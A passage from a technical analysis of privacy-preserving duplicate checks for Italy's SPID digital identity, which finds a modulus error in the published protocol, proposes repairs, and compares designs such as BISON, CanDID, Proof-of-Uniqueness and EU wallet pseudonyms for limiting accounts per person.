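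This follows from the published equations, in which the providers compute rᵗ modulo the answering provider's modulus, while B removes the disguise modulo N. The SPID version uses the same equations. At real key sizes, the two remainders would practically never agree, so the check would miss essentially every duplicate at another provider. The first test of an implementation would have revealed this.

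Two simple fixes do not work. The first is for B to run the same exchange modulo N. B would need a public exponent that matches A's secret exponent for that modulus, but computing one requires both A's secret and the factors of N, and no single party has both. The second is for all the providers to use N for their own keys. Anyone who has a matching pair of exponents for a modulus can factor it, so each provider could work out the central service's secret exponent d.

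### A repair

The check works if the parties agree on a base g and each provider publishes one extra number, gᵗ mod N, where t is its own exponent. To run a check, B picks a random number a and uses r = gᵃ mod N to disguise the tax code. B can then compute rᵗ without asking anyone by raising the published number to the power a, because (gᵗ)ᵃ equals (gᵃ)ᵗ.

With g = 2, A publishes 2²⁹ mod 55 = 17. B picks a = 2, so r = 4 as before. B then computes 17² = 289, which is 14 mod 55, the number it needed.

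| | As published | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| B sends to the central service | 18 | 18 |
| A returns | 8 | 8 |
| Central service returns to B | 2 | 2 |
| B divides by | 23 | 14 |
| Candidate pseudonym | 24 | 8 |
| Pseudonym in the registry | 8 | 8 |
| Result | No match | Match |

The repair restricts r, the number that disguises the tax code, to powers of g. Previously r could be anything, so the disguised value fitted every possible hash. With g = 2 and N = 55, the powers of g cover only 20 of the 40 numbers that have no factor in common with N. If a tax code hashed to 3, which is not one of those 20, its disguised value would also fall outside them. The central service knows the factors of N and can tell the two halves apart, so it could rule out half of all tax codes.

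To avoid this, the hash function has to produce only powers of g. One standard way is to build N from two primes p and q for which (p − 1)/2 and (q − 1)/2 are also prime, square every hash, and choose as g a square that generates all the others. Every squared hash is then a power of g, and the disguise again fits all of them. Turning the tax code into a number h and using gʰ as the hash would also give only powers of g, but it would be insecure. Anyone could raise a published gᵗ to the power h and get the hash to the power t. That equals the pseudonym raised to the public exponent e, so a thief with a copy of the registry could test guessed tax codes against it.

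Publishing gᵗ gives the central service little new information, because in every check it already sees a disguised value before and after A applies its exponent. Publishing it could also help keep providers honest. The protocol gives B no way to confirm that A used the right exponent, and using the wrong one hides a duplicate just as using the wrong modulus does. If gᵗ is published, A could attach a short proof that it used the same t, similar to the proof in the verifiable OPRF on an elliptic curve.

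Moving the whole design to an elliptic curve would also solve the problem. If the number of points on the curve is known, B can compute the inverse of its random number by itself and use it to remove the disguise, even after A and the central service have both applied their secrets. With RSA, the corresponding step requires the factors of N, so B has to disguise the tax code by multiplying it by rᵉ and then needs rᵗ to remove the disguise.

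### Ok, alarm and what happens next

The registry stores one status for each provider pseudonym. "Ok" means the person passed a provider's identity check, and "alarm" means an attempt failed or looked suspicious. Buccafurri and colleagues divide alarms into near-certain attacks and ambiguous events.

Under the protocol, a match in the global check counts as a near-certain attack, as does a forged or inconsistent token or a sign that someone has tampered with the messages. The provider must stop the enrolment immediately. The service records an alarm and keeps a log for auditing, but neither the provider nor the applicant learns anything more. The legitimate holder of the tax code faces no penalty.

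Ambiguous events include a failed identity check, a missing token and a technical fault. The provider may stop or continue, depending on its own policy. The service records an alarm, and anyone who later applies with the same tax code must pass a stricter identity check. This requirement lasts until one of these applicants succeeds, which under the rules counts as a sign that the real person has applied.

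The rules are meant to protect the victim. Buccafurri and colleagues want no blacklists or permanent exclusion, because an applicant may be the real person trying to recover from a theft. This seems sensible, but the rest of the protocol does not fully support it. The global check looks only for pseudonyms with the status ok, so a provider would not find the earlier alarms that are supposed to trigger a stricter check. The service could easily report those alarms too, but applicants with a valid token would still avoid the stricter check because they skip the global check.

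Neither paper specifies what the service should do with an alarm for a pseudonym that already has an ok. If the alarm replaced the ok, a thief could apply to A in Anna's name, fail on purpose, and then apply to B, where the check would no longer find an ok for her. A would probably recognise its own customer's tax code before that happened, but storing alarms separately from oks would be safer.

### A thief who enrols first

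Suppose Anna has no SPID, and a thief with her documents applies to B. He has no token, so B runs the global check, which finds no earlier enrolment. If he gets past the identity check, the service records 7, Anna's pseudonym at B, as ok and issues a token for the thief's key.

A year later, Anna applies to A. She has no token either, and this time the repaired global check finds the 7. A must reject her, and the service records an alarm against her pseudonym at A. Under the rules, her application counts as a near-certain attack. She does not find out why A rejected her or which provider issued the other identity. The thief can show a valid token at any other provider.

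Buccafurri and colleagues claim that their construction strongly guarantees that double SPID fraud cannot occur, even if the criminal passes an identity check. That claim does not strictly cover this case, because the thief's SPID is the first one, not the second. Anna is still worse off than she would be without the protocol, when she could at least have got her own SPID from A and used it to check for changes to her bank details.

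To help her, the central service would need a way to withdraw an ok. Both papers leave revocation for later work. Without a rule for it, Anna's pseudonym at B could stay marked ok in the registry even after B discovers the fraud and cancels the identity. Both papers are cautious about revocation because a cancellation message could let someone link records that are supposed to look unrelated.

The population register handles this case better because it can identify the person to notify. When B activates the thief's SPID, ANPR can send Anna a message through a channel that does not depend on the phone number and email address the thief gave. A blind registry cannot do this by itself, because it stores only a code, and the only contact details connected to that code are the thief's. It would need a separate trusted channel to the person, such as a letter sent to a registered address before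 the identity becomes active.

The same problem would affect many people when the registry opened, because it would be empty. Providers could fill it by running the blind evaluation for their existing customers, whose tax codes they already have. Neither paper describes this step. Without it, a thief could be the first to enrol under the tax code of almost anyone in the country. But the step would give each customer an ok in the registry and no token, because a token requires a key on the customer's own device, and this leads to the problem of the lost token.

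### An honest user without a token

Anna enrols at A, then loses the phone that holds her token's private key. She applies to B for a second SPID. She has no valid token, so B runs the global check, which finds her 8 at A, and B has to reject her.

Buccafurri and colleagues list a lost token among the ambiguous events and mention a change of device as an innocent reason for it. An applicant in that position should face a stricter check, but still be able to enrol. However, they also list a match in the global check as a near-certain attack, where the provider must stop at once. The central service issues a token only when it records an ok, so anyone who has lost a token has an ok in the registry. The rule for lost tokens would therefore almost never apply, because a working global check will find that ok unless somebody has since removed it.

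The contradiction is more than a wording error in the rules. Choosing the lenient rule would not help much, because the registry cannot distinguish Anna from a thief with her documents. Both have the right tax code, no token, and an ok at another provider. Letting Anna through would also let the thief proceed to B's identity check, just as before the protocol existed.

Anna probably still has her login at A, and the thief probably doesn't. She could log in there on a new phone and ask A to have the central service sign a new token for the same pseudonym and a new public key. The service would have to cancel the old token at the same time, which again requires revocation. This recovery would be enough for a registry that allows one enrolment per person, because B would be right to turn Anna away and she would only need to replace what she lost.

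### What each check costs

Let n be the number of providers, including the one that asks. In the global check as published, B sends one message to the central service. The service sends one to each of the other n − 1 providers, and each replies. The service then returns all the results to B in one message. The faulty exchange takes another two messages with each of the other n − 1 providers. Finally, B sends its list of candidates and the service answers. The total is 4(n − 1) + 4 = 4n messages. The repair removes the exchange between providers, which leaves 2n + 2 messages.

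| Providers | Messages as published | Messages with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 40 | 22 |
| 100 | 400 | 202 |

Ordinary enrolment adds six messages, two between the provider and the central service and four for the user's key and token. With ten providers and a 2,048-bit key, all the numbers in one published check come to about 14 kilobytes. If ten providers enrolled 6 million people a year, the rate at which SPID grew in 2022, and checked everyone, they and the central service would exchange about eight messages per second on average. Neither traffic nor computing power should be much of an obstacle.

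Availability could be a problem. A duplicate may be at any provider, so the check is complete only when all of them have replied. If each provider is reachable 99% of the time and failures are independent, at least one answer would be missing in about 9% of checks among ten providers and about 63% among 100. B would then have to make the applicant wait or accept that it might miss a duplicate. Neither paper includes a rule for choosing between these.

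Providers have to contact each other to check for duplicates because each is given different codes. The *Proof-of-Uniqueness* registry stores a single code per person, so it can find a match without contacting other issuers. Buccafurri and Licciardi suggest making their scheme more efficient by batching checks or by using threshold techniques, in which only some of the parties have to respond. Batching would reduce the number of messages but would not help when a provider is offline.

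Neither paper reports an implementation or any timings. Buccafurri and colleagues plan to test how the protocol performs with many providers. Buccafurri and Licciardi leave a full cryptographic proof to future work, along with an analysis of providers that deliberately break the rules. Such a proof would normally start by showing that the global check returns the pseudonym stored at enrolment, and trying to show this would probably have exposed the wrong modulus.

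## Who can still link or unmask registered people

The registry contains no names or tax codes, but its privacy can still fail in two ways. Someone may link Anna's records by working out that two pseudonyms belong to the same person, or unmask her by working out whose tax code a pseudonym stands for.

### What the designers claim

Buccafurri and colleagues claim that the central service cannot link pseudonyms or recover a tax code, and that a provider cannot find out where else its applicants have enrolled. They assume that the central service and the providers follow the protocol, and that no provider colludes with another provider or with the central service. They allow for dishonest applicants and for an attacker who can apply in someone else's name, tamper with messages and get past a weak identity check. They describe their supporting argument as "not a formal proof".

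The paper acknowledges one leak: the central service can tell which provider a pseudonym came from. It attributes this to patterns left by each provider's exponent, but that explanation is doubtful. An exponent that shares no factor with (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the prime factors of the RSA modulus N, only shuffles the possible values, so pseudonyms from different providers look alike. The service would know the origin anyway, because it creates the pseudonym with the provider.

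Neither paper mentions the problems described next. They follow from working through the published equations and steps.

### What the central service learns by following the rules

Suppose Ben has never enrolled anywhere and applies to provider B. In the last step of the global check, B sends the central service the pseudonyms Ben would have at every other provider. They arrive in one message, so the service can tell that they belong to one person. Ben's new pseudonym at B arrives moments later, and the service can add it to the list. If he joins provider A three years later, the list will already include his pseudonym there.

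Every first-time applicant goes through this check, so the service can build such a list for everyone just by keeping its messages. Giving each person a different code at each provider therefore hides nothing from the service. The published check avoids this leak only by accident, because it uses the wrong modulus and the numbers in the list match nobody. Correcting the modulus would reveal the links as well as the duplicates.

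Private matching would fix this by letting B check whether a candidate is in the registry without showing the candidate to the service. One method is keyword private information retrieval, in which the service runs an encrypted query against its whole database and returns an encrypted answer that only B can read. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Practical Keyword SPIR with Lightweight Clients*, tested a version on databases of up to 2²² (about 4.2 million) entries. With this version, B would learn only the record it asked for and would not have to download the 14.5 to 143.6 megabytes of preparatory data that an earlier scheme requires. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LetoPIR*, reduced the traffic by a factor of 51 to 185 compared with a 2025 scheme, with a similar amount of computation.

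SPID's 33.5 million identities are about eight times as many entries as Li, Liu and Yi tested. With ten providers, each check would need nine lookups, so six million enrolments a year would mean fewer than two lookups per second on average, which seems manageable. The bigger drawback is that the service would no longer see whether B found a match, so it would have to trust B to stop the enrolment. That could be a problem if B earns money from each person it enrols.

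The service can also link a person's pseudonyms through the public key, which, according to both papers, is the same in all of that person's tokens. The service sees this key each time it signs a token. Anna's device could prevent this link by creating a new key pair for each token, which would only require storing and backing up several keys. In the SPID version, the device also contacts the service directly, which reveals its internet address. Sending the messages through the provider, as in Buccafurri and Licciardi's general version, would hide the address.

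The service may also be able to unmask people using only its records of ordinary checks. In each check, it sees a disguised number before and after provider A applies its secret exponent. Working out the exponent from such a pair is called the discrete logarithm problem, and it is hard if the numbers are large enough. But the service knows the two prime factors of N, so it can split the problem into two easier ones, one for each prime. With a 2,048-bit key, each prime has about 1,024 bits, a size cryptographers stopped recommending for this purpose years ago. A large state might be able to solve the problem at that size. Anyone running the service who had A's exponent could compute the pseudonym at A for every tax code in Italy. A 4,096-bit key would restore the usual safety margin but double the length of the messages and slow the calculations.

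### What providers and applicants learn by following the rules

When B removes the disguise in the global check, it gets the applicant's pseudonym at every other provider, although both papers say that a provider never learns an identifier outside its own domain. B also has the applicant's tax code. If a copy of the registry leaked, B could find its own applicants in it and see which other providers they had joined.

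The service could prevent this by storing only a hash of each pseudonym, made with a secret key that is kept away from the database. B would then not recognise the stored values. But the service has to see a candidate to hash it this way, so this fix does not combine easily with private matching.

An applicant can also learn whether someone else is registered, because the global check comes before the identity check. Anyone who knows Anna's tax code can start an application at B in her name without a token. She probably has an identity somewhere if B stops the application immediately, and probably does not if B asks for documents or a video call. Buccafurri and colleagues list finding out a victim's registration status among the attacker's aims, and they require providers to give no further information, but an applicant can still infer the status from the refusal.

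This matters little for a login that most adults in Italy have, but it would matter more for a registry that mainly served a political forum or a support group. B could do the identity check before the global check, but it would then pay to verify people it has to refuse.

### What a dishonest central service can do

A central service that breaks the rules can also find out which record at A belongs to Anna by inventing a global check. It can do this because A sees only a disguised number that the service has forwarded, with no evidence that any provider asked for the check. The service disguises Anna's tax code as B would, sends 18 to A, finishes the calculation and gets 8, her pseudonym at A.

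Each guess takes one request to A, and the service could hide its guesses among real requests. If ten equally large providers together enrolled 6 million people a year, A would answer about 5.4 million requests for the other nine. Adding 1% more requests would let the service test 54,000 people a year.

The service can also link two records without guessing a tax code, because the result is the same whichever provider applies its exponent first. Anna's pseudonym is 8 at A, whose secret exponent is 29, and 7 at B, whose secret exponent is 31. The service sends 8 to B as if it were a disguised tax code, and B returns 8³¹ mod 55 = 52. It sends 7 to A, and A returns 7²⁹ mod 55 = 52. The results match, so the two pseudonyms belong to the same person. If the service instead sent B the thief's pseudonym at A, which is 27, B would return 27³¹ mod 55 = 38, which does not match Anna's 52.

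This takes one request per record, not one per pair of records. If A and B each had a million customers, two million requests would reveal every pair of pseudonyms that belongs to the same customer.

Providers could stop the commuting test with little extra work by hashing each pseudonym before it reached the service, which would then have no raw number to send to another provider. The service could still invent checks for guessed tax codes. To prevent that, the requesting provider could sign every disguised value, and the others could refuse unsigned requests. The service would then need an accomplice among the providers. The drawback is that A would learn how many applicants B has and when they apply, which B may not want a competitor to know.

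When creating its key, a dishonest service could also choose primes p and q for which p − 1 and q − 1 have only fairly small prime factors. It could then easily compute discrete logarithms and recover every provider's exponent. Lysyanskaya (2022), in *Security Analysis of RSA-BSSA*, showed that a blind signature with the same formula is also vulnerable to a maliciously chosen key. The service would have to prove, once for each key, that it built N from suitable primes, and every provider would have to check the proof.

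### Providers that look people up

A dishonest provider can run the global check on a person's tax code when nobody has applied with it, and learn whether that person has enrolled elsewhere. It can also find out where by submitting the candidate pseudonyms one at a time. A provider testing one tax code per second could get through a marketing list of a million in about 12 days.

No cryptography can remove this problem, because a check that reveals a duplicate to an honest provider reveals the same thing to one that only pretends to have an applicant. The central service can, however, limit how many queries each provider makes. Six million enrolments a year among ten providers averages about 1,640 per provider per day. A cap at twice that rate would let one provider test 1.2 million tax codes a year, so testing Italy's 59 million residents would take about 49 years. But the cap would not protect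 Anna from an employee of B who wants to look her up, because looking up one person takes only one query.

Protecting Anna requires proof that she is present. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy for institutions, recommends rate-limit tokens, fees or proof of eligibility to keep people from flooding a committee that holds an OPRF key with requests. Proof of eligibility could also prevent lookups like these. For example, the chip in Anna's identity card could sign the disguised request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request contains the card's own tax code. This would exclude applicants with paper documents unless the provider offered them another route, and a dishonest provider could falsely claim to be using that route.

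A provider can also forge tokens if the central service uses the same key to evaluate identifiers and to sign. Suppose the contents of a made-up token hash to 6. The provider picks r = 2, sends 6 × 2³ = 48 and receives 48²⁷ mod 55 = 27. Dividing by 2 mod 55 gives 41. Because 41³ mod 55 = 6, anyone who verifies the signature accepts the token. The provider could give such tokens to people who have never enrolled, letting them skip the global check at every other provider.

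A separate signing key prevents this, and the service only has to create, publish and protect one more key pair. Denis and colleagues mention an alternative in which the requester proves that the hidden message has the right form, but that would be more complicated.

### When keys and records leak together

Buccafurri and colleagues do not consider collusion, but a thief who breaks into two organisations gets the same information they would get by colluding. Suppose the thief obtains A's secret exponent t and the lists of candidates that the central service received during global checks. Each list includes the applicant's pseudonym at A, H(x)ᵈᵗ, even if the applicant never enrolled there. Raising this to the public exponent e removes d and leaves H(x)ᵗ. The thief can compute H(x)ᵗ for any guessed tax code and look for a match.

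One provider's exponent is therefore enough to unmask everyone on the lists and link them to their pseudonyms at all the other providers. Trying the tax codes of all 59 million residents would take about 33 hours on one processor core, at roughly two milliseconds per calculation.

Deleting the lists after each check would help, but nobody outside the service could confirm the deletion. With private matching, a thief would find no readable lists to steal. With a final hash, a thief would need the private key d as well as the lists, and splitting d among several servers would make it harder to obtain. In the simplest elliptic-curve version that *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* describes, the requester would then have to check a separate proof from each server.

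### A registry with one code per person

Many of these links arise because each person has a different pseudonym at every provider, and the global check has to bring them together. The *Proof-of-Uniqueness* prototype by Vozda and colleagues avoids them by using a single code per person. Vozda, in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Uniqueness for Decentralized Systems*, explains how an earlier version operates:

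1. An issuer checks who Anna is and signs a credential containing her details and a public key. Her device keeps the private key.
2. Her browser derives a hidden identifier from the credential, disguises it, and creates a zero-knowledge proof that it did this correctly.
3. Her device signs the request. The servers that share the OPRF key answer only if both the proof and the signature are valid.
4. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves Anna's code, and creates a second proof that the code came from a valid credential.
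5. A program on a public blockchain checks the second proof and rejects any code it has already recorded.

The third step is a proof of presence. Someone who has copied Anna's credential file but does not have her private key can't obtain her code.

Vozda and colleagues report that building the proof takes about 65 seconds on one desktop processor thread. That is tolerable for something a person does once. The proof is 2,144 bytes long, and one enrolment uses 615,000 gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation), compared with 21,000 for a simple payment. For the earlier version, Vozda measured about 10 seconds for the first proof and 18.5 for the second, but checking a proof on the blockchain used up to 5.6 million gas. The three servers in the newer tests ran locally, so the results do not include delays between separate organisations.

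Vozda's version used an identifier that combined personal details with the date the credential became valid. If a renewed credential had a new date, the same person would get a new code and could enrol again. Vozda and colleagues instead use an identifier that the issuer certifies as the standard one for that person. They state that the limit of one enrolment holds only if this identifier never changes and issuers coordinate how they assign it. Otherwise, someone with tax numbers from two countries could get two codes.

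The privacy guarantee does not cover an issuer that "actively probes its own identifiers". Such an issuer could sign a second credential for Anna with its own key, satisfy the proof of presence and obtain her code. The newer version ties each code to a wallet, an account on the blockchain, so the issuer could look up her code in the public registry, find her wallet and follow everything she does with it.

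Under the SPID protocol, a provider that does this learns only that Anna has enrolled and possibly where. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* avoids a central service that sees everyone's pseudonyms, but it lets a dishonest issuer learn more than it could under SPID. Keeping the registry private would reduce that risk, but the public could no longer check that the registry rejects duplicates.

### Deduplication by committee

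*CanDID*, by Maram, Malvai and colleagues, describes an earlier design that does not need issuers to cooperate. A user logs in to an existing website, such as that of the US Social Security Administration, and proves to a committee of servers that her information comes from the site, without revealing the information. Each server receives a piece of her Social Security number and holds a piece of a secret key. Together, the servers compute a code that is always the same for that number, without any server seeing the full number or key. If the code is new, they issue her a credential.

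Computing the code with four servers took 38 milliseconds of processor time. Maram and colleagues estimated that getting a credential would take 2.35 seconds in total with secure hardware. Without it, the process would take about 19 seconds, after almost eight minutes of preparation over a home internet connection.

The privacy guarantee holds as long as attackers control fewer than a third of the servers, or at most one out of four. The servers cannot determine whether a particular Social Security number is in the system. To look up Anna's number, someone would need access to her account on the government website. A thief with her password could do this, and the agency that runs the site presumably could too.

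CanDID also lets the committee cancel a stolen credential, which the two Italian papers leave to future work. To allow this, each server stores the person's public key next to her code, which makes a large breach more damaging. Social Security numbers have only nine digits, so attackers who controlled enough servers to use the secret key could compute the code for every possible number and match each public key to a person.

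Users get a separate credential for each application, so applications cannot link their users by comparing credentials. But the servers record which original credential each new one came from, to prevent anyone from getting two for the same application. Maram and colleagues therefore promise unlinkability between applications only if no server is malicious. One dishonest server could reveal that Anna's accounts at different applications belong to the same person, though it could not read her Social Security number.

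## Turning one enrolment into a limit on accounts at each platform

Finding duplicate enrolments does not by itself limit how many accounts a person has on a platform. SPID permits several identities per person, so if a forum opens an account for each SPID identity that logs in, Ben can get n accounts by enrolling with n providers.

The registry's provider pseudonyms would not help the forum, because Ben has a different one at each provider. A stricter registry could allow each person only one enrolment, but the forum would still have to recognise Ben when he came back. If his provider confirmed only that some enrolled person was logging in, he could open a new account every time. If the provider sent his tax code, the forum could count his accounts, but it would also know who he was and could match its users with those of any other platform that received tax codes.

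The forum needs something between these extremes. One option is a platform pseudonym, a code that is always the same for Ben on this forum and different on every other platform. The other is a limited supply of anonymous tokens, where each new account uses up one.

### A fixed pseudonym for each platform

Ordinary single sign-on can already give a user a separate pseudonym for each platform. Kroschewski, Lehmann and Özbay explain in *OPPID* that the provider hashes a secret key together with the user's identifier and the platform's. But at every login, the provider has to know which platform the user is visiting.

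*BISON* hides the platform by using blind evaluation with a different input. The input is the platform's name, and the key is a secret number that the provider keeps for each user. A login works like this:

1. The platform sends its name to the user's device, which checks that the name really belongs to that platform.
2. The device hashes the name to a point on an elliptic curve, multiplies the point by a random number r, and sends the result to the provider.
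3. The provider logs the user in and multiplies the point by that user's secret number. It signs the point it received together with the new one and returns both.
4. The device passes the signed pair and r to the platform.
5. The platform multiplies the hash of its own name by r and checks that this gives the first point. It then removes r from the second point, which leaves the pseudonym.

Multiplication with remainders after division by 11 can stand in for the curve. Suppose the forum's name hashes to 3, Anna's secret number is 5, and her device picks r = 2. The device sends 2 × 3 = 6. The provider computes 6 × 5 = 30 and returns the remainder, 8. To remove r, the forum multiplies by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves 1. The result is 48, which leaves 4, the same as 3 × 5. Anna's pseudonym on the forum is 4 whatever r is. At a shop whose name hashes to 8, it is 7. (With numbers this small anyone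 could work out the 5, but on a real curve that is impractical.)

The forum's check in the last step prevents Anna from getting a second pseudonym, because only one r fits each signed pair. If she claimed that r was 4, removing it would turn 8 into 2. But 4 × 3 leaves 1, not the 6 that the provider signed, so the forum would reject the login.

The whole derivation took about 3 milliseconds on an office laptop, and the user's device does not have to store anything between logins. More complicated arrangements are slower. *OrionLink* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives pseudonyms in a similar way for logins that pass through an intermediary, and each login took about 2.1 seconds, compared with roughly 0.5 seconds for the standard version.

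The provider and the forum can still unmask Anna if they work together. The forum gives the provider the pseudonym 4, and the provider multiplies the forum's hash by each customer's secret number until the result is 4. *BISON* argues that every design with fixed pseudonyms and no secret on the user's device has this weakness. The provider can always run the login as any of its customers and compare the resulting pseudonym with the one it was given. Kroschewski and colleagues accept the same limit in their protocol. To avoid it, users would have to keep secret keys and back them up.

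### One key for a person with several providers

*BISON* gives each provider account one pseudonym per platform, but a person may have accounts at several providers. If provider B gave Anna the secret number 9, her pseudonym on the forum through B would be 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 5. The forum would treat 4 and 5 as two people, so the limit would again be n accounts per person.

The providers could fix this by all using the same secret number for a given person, which they could derive from the blind RSA exchange. If a provider leaves out its own secret exponent, it gets H(x)ᵈ from the exchange, which is 18 for Anna at every provider. Each provider could then hash this value to get her secret number. In the toy version, the hash can be the remainder after division by 11, so Anna's secret number is 7 and her pseudonym on the forum is 10 through either provider.

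With a shared number, the forum would recognise Ben however many provider identities he had. The duplicate check would no longer be needed to limit his accounts, though it could still help against identity theft. But a thief who got past B's identity check in Anna's name would receive Anna's pseudonyms, and could log in to her existing accounts on every platform that relied on the pseudonyms alone. With separate numbers, the thief could only open new accounts.

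Sharing the number also lets any provider that could query the central service about Anna's tax code compute her pseudonym on any platform. The central service could do this on its own, because it has d.

*SyRA* (2025) reduces this power by giving the key to the user and dividing the issuer's role among several parties. These parties jointly turn the user's identifier, even a guessable one, into a secret key. The user's device derives one pseudonym per platform from the key and signs messages under it, without contacting the issuers again. Issuing the key and deriving the pseudonym both use verifiable random functions, which are keyed functions that prove their output is correct.

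The same identifier always produces the same key, so someone who applies twice gains nothing. The issuers therefore do not need records of earlier users, and there is no registry to steal. Enough issuers acting together could still recompute anyone's key, so the division protects users only if the issuers are independent.

### Pseudonyms in the EU wallet

The European Digital Identity Wallet is an app that holds an identity record issued by a Member State. In *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025) sketch how the wallet could limit accounts without letting the state track the wallet's users.

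Each wallet holds a long random secret called a seed. The issuer signs an identity record that contains a sealed version of the seed, without seeing the seed itself. The wallet then computes

pseudonym = F(seed; platform name, index)

where F is a keyed function whose outputs look random, and the index is a whole number from 1 to k. The platform chooses k. The wallet sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that the person holds a valid record, that the record contains this seed, and that the pseudonym comes from the seed, the platform's name and an allowed index.

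With k = 1, Ben can have one account on the forum. With k = 3, he can have three, and the forum cannot tell that they belong to the same person. The issuer never had the seed, so it cannot recompute his pseudonyms even if the forum helps, a protection that *BISON* cannot offer.

The limit depends on the issuer accepting only one seed per person. Someone with two seeds can open 2k accounts at each platform, or six when k = 3. The issuer can enforce the one-seed rule by keeping a record of the sealed seeds, or by having each person carry their old seed over into each new identity record without revealing it.

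If Anna loses her phone and has no backup, the issuer can either accept a new seed, which lets her open a second set of accounts on every platform, or refuse, which leaves her unable to prove that her old pseudonyms are hers or to create new ones. Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend encrypted backups, but existing services generally restore only to the same kind of phone. An easy way to export the seed would help Anna switch phones, but it would also help someone who forced her to hand it over. Anyone who obtained her seed could link all her accounts, including old ones. In one of the two versions Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest, a future quantum computer could also link pseudonyms created today.

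### A counted supply of tokens

In Porcelli's Clear Human Web, websites count tokens and do not give visitors fixed pseudonyms. The scheme is for admitting readers, but a platform could limit accounts in the same way:

1. Once per epoch, the person's browser asks an issuer for tokens.
2. The issuer asks the person's wallet to prove that it holds a valid identity record, without a name or any other detail. It also asks for the pseudonym that the wallet uses with this issuer.
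3. The issuer checks the record and looks up how many tokens it has already given to that pseudonym in this epoch.
4. The issuer blind-signs k random numbers chosen by the browser, using RSA, and these become the tokens.
5. When the person visits a site, the browser hands over one token. The site verifies the signature, checks that it has not seen the token before, and opens a session.

Because the signature is blind, the issuer cannot recognise a token that a site later shows it. The issuer uses a new signing key in each epoch, and old tokens expire with the old key.

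These steps enforce Porcelli's limit of Σkᵢ visitors per person, where kᵢ is the number of tokens that issuer i signs for each person in an epoch. Each new session uses up one token, and the site accepts only unused tokens signed with the current key of an issuer on its list. If three issuers allow one, two and two tokens, the limit is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5.

This limit applies per epoch, so it would not cap the total number of accounts that stay open. If epochs last a month and the forum asks for a token only when someone opens an account, Ben can add five accounts every month and have 60 after a year. To keep him at five, the forum would have to require another token each month for every account he keeps active. Maleki and colleagues proposed recurring challenges for much the same reason.

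Account tokens should also be separate from reading tokens. The current design requires a token for each session on any site, so Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above what a reader needs. If an issuer gave each person 100 reading tokens a month and the forum accepted them for accounts, the limit would be 100 accounts per person from that issuer alone. The design already has a separate allowance for badges showing that a person vouches for a website, so an issuer could presumably add another for accounts.

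A token can also be used once at every site that accepts its issuer. Using the same token at several sites lets them link the visits, so a careful user uses each token only once. In the example with three issuers, that user gets five sessions across the whole web, while an operator who does not care about being linked gets five on each site.

A dishonest site can also exploit this by taking the token Anna spends there and presenting it to the forum to open an account. If 10,000 people visited the site, its operator could open up to 10,000 forum accounts. The forum could prevent this by accepting only tokens tied to its own name, which the design also supports. The browser would then have to contact the issuer at sign-up, and the issuer would learn when that happened. That seems acceptable for opening an account, which people do rarely, but not for every visit to a news site.

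### When the sum no longer holds

Porcelli's bound holds only if every accepted issuer is honest. An issuer that skips the identity check or signs extra tokens can let any number of visitors into each site that accepts it, until that site removes its key. Because the tokens are anonymous, a site would see only that many valid tokens came from the same issuer.

The bound also requires each person to have only one pseudonym at each issuer, because the issuer counts tokens by pseudonym. EU wallets do not guarantee this. They must be able to create a different pseudonym for each organisation that asks, but the current technical concept also requires them to let users hold several pseudonyms at the same organisation and delete them. Ben can get his tokens, delete his pseudonym, create another and ask again. He can also install more than one wallet on the same phone, and the concept does not tie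 a pseudonym to the identity record shown with it.

| Issuer | Tokens per pseudonym | Ben has one pseudonym at each | Ben has four at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Most visitors on one site | | 5 | 20 |

Being able to change pseudonyms protects users from tracking. According to *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)* from AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, users must be able to create and manage their own pseudonyms, and a service may refuse pseudonyms only if the law requires it. An issuer could instead count tokens by the signed identity record, which is recognisable when the wallet shows it in the ordinary way. But AEPD warns that an issuer and a website can use the same record to trace someone. Wallets may in future hold a batch of copies and show each only once, in which case counting by record would also fail.

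A blind registry could enforce the missing condition. Before giving out tokens, the issuer would ask for the person's tax code or a similar identifier and compute the registry code, which stays the same when Ben changes his pseudonym. If the registry also let each person use only one issuer per epoch, the limit would fall from the sum of the issuers' allowances (five in the example) to the largest single allowance (two). But the issuer would learn who the person is, which Porcelli's design avoids. To prevent this, the wallet would have to disguise the identifier before sending it and prove that it did so correctly, much as the browser does in *Proof-of-Uniqueness*.

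The EU plans a wallet pseudonym with a built-in limit on accounts at each platform, which the European Commission has discussed as a defence against troll farms. The wallet's technical framework still lists the limit as a requirement and describes it as necessary in the long run, but the current concept does not support it.

The wallets are only now being introduced. EU law requires every Member State to provide at least one by December 2026, free to individuals. Porcelli's issuers would also have to wait for the rules on registering organisations that want to query wallets, which apply from 24 December. A phone can already prove possession of an identity record in zero knowledge in under a second, but the EU's reference wallet app did not have this feature switched on at the end of October. The published version of the proof also reveals at least one personal detail, and the EU specifications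 for such proofs do not cover pseudonyms.

### What unlinkability costs

A system can strictly limit each person's accounts on every platform while keeping those accounts unlinkable between platforms. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines both properties formally and presents constructions that achieve them together. But unlinkability hides the total number of accounts behind a campaign. If a marketing firm pays 200 people for their accounts and each platform allows one per person, the firm can have 200 accounts on each of 20 platforms, or 4,000 altogether. Platforms can't discover that the same 200 people are behind all of them, even by combining their records.

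Bans do not carry over either. If the forum bans Ben for fake reviews, the shop cannot tell that his account there belongs to the same person. Platforms could share bans by using a shared name when they derive pseudonyms, as *BISON* allows for related services. But they could then also link everything he does across them.

How well a ban works on the forum itself depends on how many pseudonyms each person can have and how long they last. With one fixed pseudonym per person, Ben cannot come back. If the forum allows three, he can carry on with the other two, because the forum cannot tell that they are his. Mayrhofer and colleagues mention that a platform could replace pseudonyms every day or week to protect its users' privacy, but its bans would then lapse just as often.

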